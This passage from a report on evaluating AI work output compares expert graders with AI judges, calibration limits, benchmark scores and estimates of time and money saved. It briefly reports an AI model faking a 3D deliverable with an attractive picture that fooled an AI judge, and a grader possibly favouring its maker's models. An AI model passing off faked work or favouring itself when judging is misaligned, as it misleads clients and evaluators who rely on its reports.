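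Researchers could tell grading errors apart from differences in standards by having graders re-grade some outputs a few weeks later. A grader who contradicts herself has made a mistake or has no firm view. If she repeats her verdict and a colleague repeats the opposite one, they have different standards, and the study should report the acceptance rate under each standard.

### Whether experienced graders are stricter

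Experience could make graders stricter or more lenient, and the studies offer little evidence either way. A senior lawyer, for example, may reject a memo because of a risk that a junior colleague has never encountered, but may also accept an unusual but sound argument that the junior would mark as wrong.

The MIT survey comes closest to testing whether experience affects ratings, but its equations include workers' age, not their years in the job. Older workers were slightly more lenient. If a worker's expected acceptance rate is 60%, the rate for someone 30 years older with the same education, income and several other characteristics is about 64%. Age is a poor substitute for experience, since a 55-year-old may have changed occupation last year.

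Comparing the studies doesn't show whether experience changes how experts rate AI output. GDPval's professionals had far more experience than the survey requires, but they also judged longer work and compared it with another professional's version, so a difference in results could come from the tasks or the method. A direct test would have people with one, five and twenty years in the same occupation grade the same outputs. It would matter most in jobs where juniors write drafts and seniors approve them, because a senior may send back work that a junior rated "usable without edits".

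## Whether AI judges can replace the experts

Expert grading is slow and hard to repeat. A GDPval comparison took a professional over an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model add up to about a year of full-time work. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI on executives' decisions, points out that adding newer models gets harder over time because the organization loses access to the experts who graded the earlier ones. New experts would score somewhat differently, so researchers would have to reconcile the new scores with the old ones.

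Many published scores come from AI judges. These judges are fairly good at ranking models by the quality of their work, but they are often badly wrong about how much of the work is acceptable. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or use rough corrections, such as asking the judge several times and combining the answers.

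### Ranking, score level and averages

Lyu and Thompson check whether AI judges rank outputs as workers do, whether they give similar scores, and whether their averages for whole tasks and occupations match the workers'. A judge can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. In their example, a worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-drafted case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on the MIT survey's scale, where 7 or higher means usable without edits. An AI judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's ranking matches the worker's exactly, but the worker rates three summaries as usable without edits and the judge rates none that way.

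Adding four points to every score would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the judge were too harsh on one kind of work and too generous on another. Suppose workers give engineering answers an average of 8 and teaching answers an average of 6, while the judge gives them 5 and 7. The judge could still rank the answers within each task perfectly, but anyone relying on its averages would conclude that AI is better at teaching than at engineering. Lyu and Thompson found over 7,000 pairs of task instances with this pattern, including one from civil engineering and psychology teaching.

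### Thirty-three judges and 4,501 ratings

In a test they call O\*NET-BENCH, Lyu and Thompson had seven AI models score 4,501 answers that workers had already rated in the MIT survey. They used 33 set-ups. In the simplest, the prompt assigns the model an occupation and experience, presents the answer as a colleague's work, and asks the model to fill in the workers' questionnaire. Other set-ups show the model all the answers to a task together, give it an example with real ratings, or combine several judges. Lyu and Thompson also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 36,649 other ratings from the survey.

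Pair accuracy measures how well a judge ranks answers. For every pair of answers to which a worker gave different scores, the judge gets one point for putting them in the same order, half a point for a tie and nothing for the opposite order. Pair accuracy is the average, so guessing gives 0.5. All 33 set-ups did better, with a median of 0.631 and a best score of 0.658.

A much simpler program did almost as well. It counts how often each word appears in an answer, gives less weight to words that are common across answers, and predicts a score from the result. It was trained on the same 36,649 ratings and doesn't use the task or the occupation, but its pair accuracy was 0.643, higher than the median AI judge's. It may have partly learned to recognize which model wrote an answer, since newer models use different words and tend to write better answers. Another program that used only an answer's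 length and position reached 0.592. Much of the AI judges' accuracy could therefore come from superficial features.

However, 0.658 may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks. If workers disagree with one another as much as GDPval's graders do, no judge could come close to 1.

The judges' scores differ far more than their rankings do. The table shows the average difference for some of the set-ups, in points on the nine-point scale.

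| Judge | Pair accuracy | Average difference from workers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one answer at a time | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, answers together, with example | 0.601 | −2.47 | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answers together, with example | 0.619 | −2.09 | 28.3% |
| Trained Qwen, answers together, with example | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one answer at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
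| Trained Qwen, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one answer at a time | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-count program | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| **Workers** | | | **61.1%** |

The estimated acceptance rate for the same answers ranges from 3.0% to 97.9% depending on the judge, with a median of 43.9%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that absolute scores would probably change more than pairwise verdicts when researchers switch judges. Opus 4.7 and the trained Qwen that sees one answer at a time rank answers equally well, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart, a difference that pair accuracy would not have revealed.

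Most of the judges are stricter than the workers, with 29 of the 33 set-ups scoring lower on average. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored all 45,796 answers, and each gave the top score of 9 to fewer than one in 2,000, while workers gave it to about a quarter. Showing the judges the answers together, adding rated examples or doing both helped little, and the eight set-ups that did so had a median acceptance rate of only 35%.

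Some of the AI judges' strictness may be justified. A model that recalculates every total will find errors that a worker in a paid survey overlooks, and with only one worker's rating per answer, Lyu and Thompson can't tell whether the worker or the judge was wrong. But the judges disagree with one another as much as they disagree with the workers, so most of them must be wrong whichever standard is used.

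A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS-120B rated answers only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher because its scores vary less. Suppose a worker rates five answers 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9, while a judge gives each of them a 7. Both average 7, but the worker accepts only the three answers rated 8 or 9, while the judge accepts all five.

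These errors also appear when ratings are grouped by occupation. Workers accepted more than half of the answers in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Opus 4.7 did so in one. The trained Qwen that scores one answer at a time disagreed with the workers' majority in 31.3% of occupations, which is no better than labelling every occupation acceptable. The workers' own majorities are uncertain because each occupation has only around 15 ratings, but the disagreement persists in the 102 occupations where the majority is clear.

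In one case, a judge got better at ranking answers but worse at estimating average scores for occupations. When the trained Qwen saw all the answers together with an example, instead of one at a time, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658. But the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The judge had apparently begun to score answers by their place within the group, so the best of five poor answers would score about the same as the best of five good ones. Lyu and Thompson fixed their criteria in advance and found the same reversal in a separate set of ratings. The other models showed no clear decline, so this isn't a general argument against showing answers together.

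Researchers can reduce the error by choosing the judge whose acceptance rate is closest to the workers'. Lyu and Thompson simulated this by picking a judge using half of the tasks and testing it on the other half. The judge's acceptance rate was off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 10.5 points when they chose the judge with the best pair accuracy, and the change lowered pair accuracy only slightly. Choosing by average score produced the largest error, 17.3 points, because it always selected GPT-OSS-120B.

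### What calibration repairs

If a judge is consistently too strict, researchers can try to correct its scores through calibration. They collect human ratings for some of the outputs, work out which score on the workers' scale a judge's 4, for example, usually corresponds to, and translate all the judge's scores accordingly. Lyu and Thompson fitted the translation on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every task.

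Calibration almost completely removed the error in the average score but did little to help predict how a worker would rate a particular answer. The best calibrated judge explained 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Its typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 points for simply giving every answer the workers' average score. Some of the remaining error comes from arbitrary differences in the workers' ratings, which no judge could predict, so the judge may track the real quality of answers better than 8.5% suggests.

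Calibrating the average also doesn't correct the acceptance rate. Because the judge's scores contain little information, the calibrated scores cluster around the workers' average of 6.97, just below the threshold of 7, so a tiny shift moves many answers across it. When Lyu and Thompson estimated the acceptance rate by counting calibrated scores of 7 or higher, the median error was still 10.7 percentage points, down from 24.0 before calibration.

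Calibrating the judge directly for acceptance, using the share of answers at each judge score that workers had accepted, cut the error in the overall acceptance rate to 0.1 points or less. But taking the rate from the workers' ratings alone was just as accurate, so the judge did not improve the estimate.

A calibrated judge would be more valuable if it could score new models without new human ratings. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index.

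### Why the Remote Labor Index's judge passed faked work

The Index's judge is an AI agent that is supposed to open the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real software, inspect both as a client would, and decide whether to accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety calibrated it on four older models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these models' work, and the researchers set the judge's pass threshold so that it accepted about the same share. They then applied the judge to two new models.

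| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while people accepted 15. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 45 and people accepted 20. The 3.3% acceptance rate corresponds to only about 32 accepted deliverables, which is little data for setting a threshold, but the Center for AI Safety reports similar overestimates across the reasonable range of thresholds.

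The judge's main weakness is that it struggles with professional software, just like the agents it grades. For example, a judge has to open the 3D project to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was faked. A judge that can't reliably operate the program will grade the picture instead.

This also explains why calibration stopped working. Older models' failures often looked bad, so appearance predicted fairly well whether a client would accept the work. Newer models produce attractive pictures even when the files behind them are useless, so the old threshold lets through work that a client would reject. Nobody can detect this change without new human verdicts.

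The critic agent in the July 2026 set-up may have made this worse. Its reviews lead to fixes for the faults an AI can detect but leave the ones it misses, which an AI judge would probably miss too. The Center for AI Safety could test this by having the judge grade work produced with and without the critic.

The judge still ranked the models well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order, and it correctly placed both new models well above the older ones. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do. A business relying on the judge's scores would expect GPT-5.5 to complete about one project in six, when the true figure is one in sixteen.

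### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built an AI judge for GDPval from GPT-5 and trained it to compare deliverables in the style of the professional graders. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 52.5%, as in the earlier illustration, agreement between experts is 18 points above chance and agreement between the judge and an expert is 13 points above. The five-point gap is therefore more than a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

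These figures exclude 12 of the 220 published tasks because the grader can't assess them reliably. It has no internet access, runs only Python programs and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Some documents also display differently for it because it lacks the right fonts. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

The AI grader agreed with experts less often on OpenAI's own stronger models. Human graders also agree less about strong models, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the AI grader came closest to human levels of agreement on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier research in which models preferred their own answers. Agreement rates can't confirm that this happened here, because they don't show which models the grader's errors favored. Publishing the grader's win rate for each model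 next to the experts' would show whether it favors OpenAI's models. Any such bias could affect the GDPval scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which may come from this grader.

A judge can agree with experts on most comparisons and still produce a score far from theirs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge's pass rate can be wrong by as much as its disagreement rate, in either direction. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons and there are no ties. A judge that agrees with them 66% of the time could report any win rate from 6% to 74%. It would reach these extremes only if all its errors favored the same side. Usually some errors cancel out, but there is no way to tell how many from the agreement rate. A judge would have to agree with experts more than 99% of the time to guarantee the correct order of two models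 that are two points apart.

### GDPval scores without a professional's work

The newest scores on GDPval's tasks come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version called GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 published tasks with the same tools and up to 250 turns per task. An AI judge then decides which of two models did better work on the same task, without seeing the models' names. Artificial Analysis picks the judge for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. An earlier version used only Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

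The results become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

expected share of wins for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. These are some of the ratings that its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed in late November 2026. Where a model has several settings, the rating is for the highest one.

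| Model | Released | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | November 2026 | 1809 | ±24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1733 | ±24 |

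By this formula, error-free judges would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, but to that of Muse Wonder Full only 51% of the time. The margins of error are too wide to say which of the top few models is best, but Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly behind.

These comparisons don't include any professional's deliverables, so a rating of 1866 can't be converted into GDPval's win-or-tie rate. The rating also doesn't show whether a client or manager would accept any of the work, since the ratings could be the same even if every model produced unusable spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis could add the human deliverables to the comparisons, which would at least show how the judges rank them against the models' work.

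The ratings are also a poor measure of progress over time. GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428, but the scale has since changed, so the 438-point gap between that rating and Opus 5.5's doesn't measure improvement.

Using judges from three companies limits how much any judge favors its own company's models, but it doesn't remove biases they share. Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges score longer answers and answers with lists higher, regardless of quality. Lyu and Thompson found that their best-ranking judge also gave longer answers higher scores than equally well-rated shorter ones. GDPval-AA's judges also get each document as text and images instead of working with it in its own program. They may miss the fault in a spreadsheet that looks right but breaks when someone changes a number, much as the Remote Labor Index's judge missed the broken 3D model.

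### How many expert verdicts a judge can save

Researchers don't have to choose between experts and AI judges. They can have a judge grade thousands of outputs and experts grade a few hundred of the same ones, then use the experts' verdicts to correct the judge:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the outputs that both graded

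A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The result is right on average however biased the judge is, but it is only precise if the judge and the experts usually make the same distinctions. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than a certain share of the expert verdicts, provided that researchers choose the outputs at random:

greatest possible saving = ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Having the judge grade more outputs doesn't raise this limit.

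Their main result concerns new models that are better than the judge. If the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the new model succeeds, ρ² can't be above 0.5. Using the judge then reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by at most half.

Suppose a strong model produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. A judge flags all the bad ones but also 10 of the good ones. It agrees with the experts on 90% of the outputs, but only half of the outputs it flags are bad. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' (ρ²) is 0.44, so researchers using the judge would still need about 560 expert verdicts to match the precision of 1,000 without it. As the model improves, there are fewer real failures to find, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags.

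The same reasoning applies when successes are rare, because the correlation is equally strong whether one counts successes or failures. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had 15 real successes, but the judge passed about 43 projects, so at least 28 of its passes were wrong. Even if it recognized all 15 successes, ρ² would be about 0.31, and the judge could replace at most 31% of the human evaluations in a larger set of similar projects. In the MIT survey, the best calibrated judge explained 8.5% of the variation in scores, so it could replace at most 8.5% of the human ratings needed to estimate the average score. In Lyu and Thompson's simulations, the gains were small at best, and precision was sometimes slightly worse than with human ratings alone.

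Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons. The saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far smaller. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no increased the saving somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit for models as good as the judge. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

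A weak judge can get the ranking wrong. Suppose researchers use the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and the models they test correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer counts as an error because it differs from the key, so the best model comes last. The problem is less extreme in open-ended work, since a judge can recognize a good report that it couldn't have written. But a judge that ranked older models well may still misrank models that surpass it.

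The limit is looser when judging is much easier than doing the work. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can save up to three quarters of the expert verdicts. Researchers can try to make judging easier by giving the judge a narrower question. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, one AI judge lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another checks each one against the documents. A single serious fabrication reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Artificial Analysis added this check because lawyers in Harvey's studies often chose between two thorough answers by looking for made-up facts. Comparing a memo with its sources is easier for a language model than deciding whether a partner would sign it. But the check doesn't cover whether the memo applies the law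 correctly, so a lawyer would still have to judge that.

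## From an accepted output to time and money saved

Someone has to check AI work before using it and redo whatever fails. GPT-5 completed GDPval's tasks about 90 times as fast as professionals did, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that professionals who reviewed its work and redid the failures would work only 1.12 times as fast as they do without it. Better models raise this figure, but even with a perfect model, professionals would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend almost two hours reviewing each deliverable.

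### Trying once and redoing the failures

The professionals estimated that one of the 220 published tasks would take them 404 minutes on average, and colleagues checked their estimates. Reviewing an AI deliverable takes 109 minutes, based on the average time graders spent when they first graded a task. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, and 39% of its deliverables win or tie.

Suppose a professional has GPT-5 attempt a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough:

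average time = model's time + review time + share rejected × professional's time

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes per task. The proportional saving in money is slightly larger. At median wages, the professional's own work costs $361 and the review $86, while GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. The average cost falls by a factor of 1.18, to about $307.

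The attempt saves time only if the work it spares her takes longer than the attempt and the review:

win-or-tie rate × 404 > 4.5 + 109

The break-even rate is therefore about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

The same rule works for any task. If a letter takes 30 minutes to write and 15 to check, AI has to get it right more than half the time to save time overall. The 60% acceptance rate in the MIT worker survey could therefore mean a large saving on work that is quick to check, but none where checking takes more than 60% as long as doing the work.

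The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5.2, the newest model whose GDPval score OpenAI attributes to human graders. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.2 takes as long as GPT-5 and that reviews take as long as before.

| Model | Wins or ties | Average time per task | Times as fast as working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
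| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 231 minutes | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 218 minutes | 1.85 |
| A model that never loses | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.56 |

Reviewing takes up 30% of the professional's average time per task with GPT-5 and half with GPT-5.2 Pro. This fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that workers will spend relatively more of their time checking AI output as models do more of the work. Faster models would hardly help at this point, but if reviews took half as long, GPT-5.2 Pro would make the professional 2.5 times as fast as they are without it.

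Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. With GPT-5, she would need an average of 113.5 ÷ 0.39 minutes, or about 291, which is 1.39 times as fast as working unaided. This assumes that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 instead succeeded 68% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but she would need an average of 651 minutes per task, because each hard task would take ten attempts on average. In practice she would give up sooner. She would also learn from each failure how to improve the request, and later reviews would go faster, so Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the time saved.

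### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Under the formula, the professional redoes everything that loses, but on the second experts' ratings only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. If she redid only those, she would need 186 minutes on average and work 2.2 times as fast. If she instead repaired everything that lost, and repairs took half as long as doing the task from scratch, she would work 1.7 times as fast. Both figures are far above 1.12, so how she handles a mediocre draft matters about as much as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

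The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing human work. Many firms have a supervisor read a report before it goes to a client, whoever wrote it. If that review also takes 109 minutes, the task takes 513 minutes without AI, and GPT-5 makes it 1.20 times as fast.

Other simplifications overstate the gain. The formula multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, as if failures were equally common on short and long tasks, but GPT-5 lost more often on the long ones. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and the rest take about eleven and a half. If GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of the short tasks and 28% of the long ones, its average is still 39%, but the gain falls from 1.12 to 1.03 because most of the tasks the professional has to redo are long.

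Even the 404 minutes is uncertain. The same paper's summary of the 220 tasks gives an average length of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With that figure, the break-even rate would be 20% and GPT-5's gain would be 1.24. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The review time could be an overestimate, because graders also had to rank the versions and explain their verdicts, which someone checking her own assistant's draft wouldn't do. It could also be an underestimate, because the graders had a finished human version to compare with the AI's, which makes omissions easier to spot.

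The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad deliverable, so its biggest omission is the cost of the mistakes she misses. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors. About two in a hundred of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If reviewers missed a quarter of those, one task in 200 would result in an undetected catastrophic error. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, or $10,800 over 200 tasks, so an error that cost more than that would wipe out the saving. An unfortunate email to a customer probably costs less, but a wrong diagnosis could cost far more. Professionals also make expensive mistakes, so a fair comparison would count only the additional ones, but GDPval didn't measure how often the human deliverables were catastrophic.

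### What the Remote Labor Index's agents earned

The Remote Labor Index measures success in dollars more directly, by adding up what freelancers had charged for the projects that an agent completed. Mazeika and colleagues call this "dollars earned", although no client paid an agent anything. In October 2025, Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, which is 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, because the six projects it completed had an average price of only $287. Agents can also rank differently by dollars than by number of projects. GPT-5 earned $1,180 from four projects, while Grok 4 earned $858 from five.

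Scale Labs' public table has no dollar figures for newer models. If the 99 projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed in November 2026 had the same average price as Manus's six, they would be worth about $28,000, or 20% of the total. The true figure could be well above or below this, since a few very large projects account for much of the total value. The prices are what freelancers charged at the time, mostly within the five years before the study, and are not adjusted for inflation.

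A second measure, called autoflation, is the fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects when the client uses the cheapest method that works for each one:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method ÷ total cost using only freelancers)

If an agent fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the calculation uses the freelancer's price. By October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had measured a cost reduction of about 4%. This is more than three times Manus's share of the money because the measure combines the successes of all the agents. The agents must mostly have succeeded at different projects, since their combined earnings would have been only 4.6% of the total even if no two had completed the same one.

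A client couldn't have saved that 4% without knowing in advance which agent would succeed at which project. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the time needed to identify them. Claude Fable 5 has an automation rate of 15.8%. If each attempt cost the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 limit of $150, and the success rate were the same at every project price, trying it first would pay off only on projects for which a freelancer would charge more than $950. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the median project costs only $200, and the client would still have to inspect the result.

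Scale Labs also lists a measure called "cost savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project, so cheap projects count as much as expensive ones. If an agent cuts the cost of a $50 logo by 90% and fails at a $5,000 animation, the average saving is 45%, but the client's total bill falls by less than 1%.

### Work that the tests leave out

GDPval's figure of 44 minutes saved with GPT-5 applies only if the professional already has a complete request. In an office, someone has to find the files, decide what is needed and explain it. If she would have done all this for her own work anyway, it takes no extra time. But she may need to write down things she already knows, such as which of two spreadsheets is out of date, and if that takes 44 minutes, the saving is gone.

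To test how GPT-5 handles missing context, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the task requests to 42% of their original length on average. They left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded the work, and GPT-5 did worse than with the full requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier version of the task set, so the win rates don't match the published ones. They also didn't give the short requests to professionals, who would probably have done worse too, though perhaps by less, since a colleague who is unsure about the format can ask, while GPT-5 had to guess.

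These tests mostly exclude the work of asking questions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, 43 were eligible and 23 are in the final set. They point out that an AI could complete every project in the Index and still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

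GDPval has gaps too. Its published tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks, though they cover 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills and 26 of its 41 types of work activity. Many of the missing tasks probably resemble the ones it covers, and a model that can write one kind of report can usually write another. But the researchers chose tasks that end in a file, so the missing ones must include more of the meetings, phone calls and supervision that fill a manager's week.

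Some of the tasks have also become easier since they were written. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. An analyst at the time had to make a forecast and be accountable for it, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Agents with an expert to correct them

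Upwork, the freelance marketplace that supplied much of the Remote Labor Index, has tested whether expert feedback makes AI agents more useful. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 simple fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Experienced freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the agents' work. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion. If it didn't, an expert could comment on each criterion, and the agent tried again.

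| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork announced that working with people raised AI agents' completion rates "by up to 70%". That figure describes GPT-5, whose rate rose 14 percentage points, from 19.6% to 33.5%, leaving two thirds of the jobs unfinished. When agents retried a failed job with an expert's comments, they failed again about four times in five. The benefit also varied by type of work. Claude's completion rate rose from 68% to 84% in software development but only from 21% to 27% in administrative support.

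These jobs were easy by Upwork's standards. According to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*, nearly all of them cost less than $500, and such work makes up less than 6% of the value of services sold on Upwork. According to the paper, the agents also received the rubric, which an ordinary client wouldn't write. But they had only simple tools and no web access, and the models date from 2025. VentureBeat quotes Upwork's technology chief as saying that agents "aren't that good", but that may no longer be true of late-2026 models.

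A client might still reject a job that the rubrics count as complete. Upwork warns that the rubrics don't cover tone or style, so a completed job may fall short of what a professional would deliver. Upwork earns its money from freelancers' work, so it has an interest in finding that AI needs them.

The experts in this study only commented on the AI's output. In an office, an expert who saw that a spreadsheet lacked one column would probably add it herself, so the completion rate for AI and expert together could be close to 100%. The AI's economic usefulness would then depend on whether the two of them need less time than the expert alone, which the completion rates don't measure.

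Yi and colleagues do offer a way to decide when feedback is worth paying for. They define the expected net value of a method as its success rate times the value of the finished job, minus the method's cost. Feedback is then better than AI alone if the job is worth more than:

break-even value = extra cost of feedback ÷ increase in success rate

Suppose GPT-5 alone costs $1 per job and GPT-5 with feedback costs $15. Paying for feedback then makes sense on jobs worth more than about $100 (14 ÷ 0.139). In the paper's illustration, AI alone is best for low-value jobs, AI with feedback for more valuable ones, and a freelancer for the most valuable. But if a freelancer charges $60 and always succeeds, she is better than GPT-5 alone on any job worth more than $73, and feedback is never the best choice. If she charges $100, feedback is best for jobs worth between about $101 and $128. At success rates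 this low, a client would rarely want to hire an expert only to give feedback.

### What happened to demand for freelancers

Another way to test the link between capability and savings is to see whether clients buy less human work. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) compares Upwork contracts before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, across types of work that are more and less exposed to AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), the study covered 2,259,060 contracts with 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026, and demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%.

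This fall is small compared with acceptance rates of 60%, but the two figures measure different things. A client who can get a first draft for almost nothing may post jobs he wouldn't have paid for before, which would hide some of the substitution. Freelancers can also use AI, in which case the client still hires someone and the time saved goes to the freelancer.

Prices may have changed more than the number of jobs. In the exposed categories, a freelancer's education, job history, ratings and profile became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hire, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. One explanation is that AI has made the work of average and excellent freelancers more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for experience. If so, AI could lower experts' earnings without replacing any of them, and acceptance rates would not measure that loss.

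Upwork's data suggest that some demand has moved to AI-related work. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from this conclusion, and clients may be using AI for projects that were already large.

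None of these studies measures how much time an accepted output saves. To measure that, a company would have to let a randomly chosen half of its staff use AI on their normal work, and record the hours spent writing requests, reviewing outputs and correcting them, as well as the quality of the work delivered.

### Last-mile costs

A business may also have to spend money adapting a general AI system to its work before the system is useful, for instance by training it on the company's own examples or connecting it to the company's software. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates the effect of these "last-mile costs" for computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. About 80% of workers' vision tasks were technically possible to automate, but after last-mile costs only 23% of them, measured by pay, were worth automating.

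One of its examples is a bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking ingredient quality is about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. The minimum viable scale is the size at which AI and human labor cost the same. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general theory of automation, in which AI's advantage over workers depends on how much of a task a firm does, because each task has a fixed cost.

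The 23% figure probably doesn't apply to language models. Brookings assumes that each use needs its own trained system, but an office worker can paste a request into a chatbot that millions of others also use. Similarly, a small bakery might now photograph its flour and ask a general model. Brookings also estimates that AI would be cheaper than workers for up to 88% of vision work, measured by pay, if providers served whole industries and kept prices competitive.

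Fixed costs remain, though, when AI has to use a company's records and systems. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 on connecting a model to its accounts, setting access rules and training staff. With GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate and GPT-5's running costs, the saving under GDPval's method would be about $180 per task, so the firm would recover its money after about 111 tasks. That would take five weeks for an accounting firm with 100 such tasks a month, but more than four years for a shop with two a month. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect last-mile costs to limit adoption most among smaller firms.

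### From tasks to jobs

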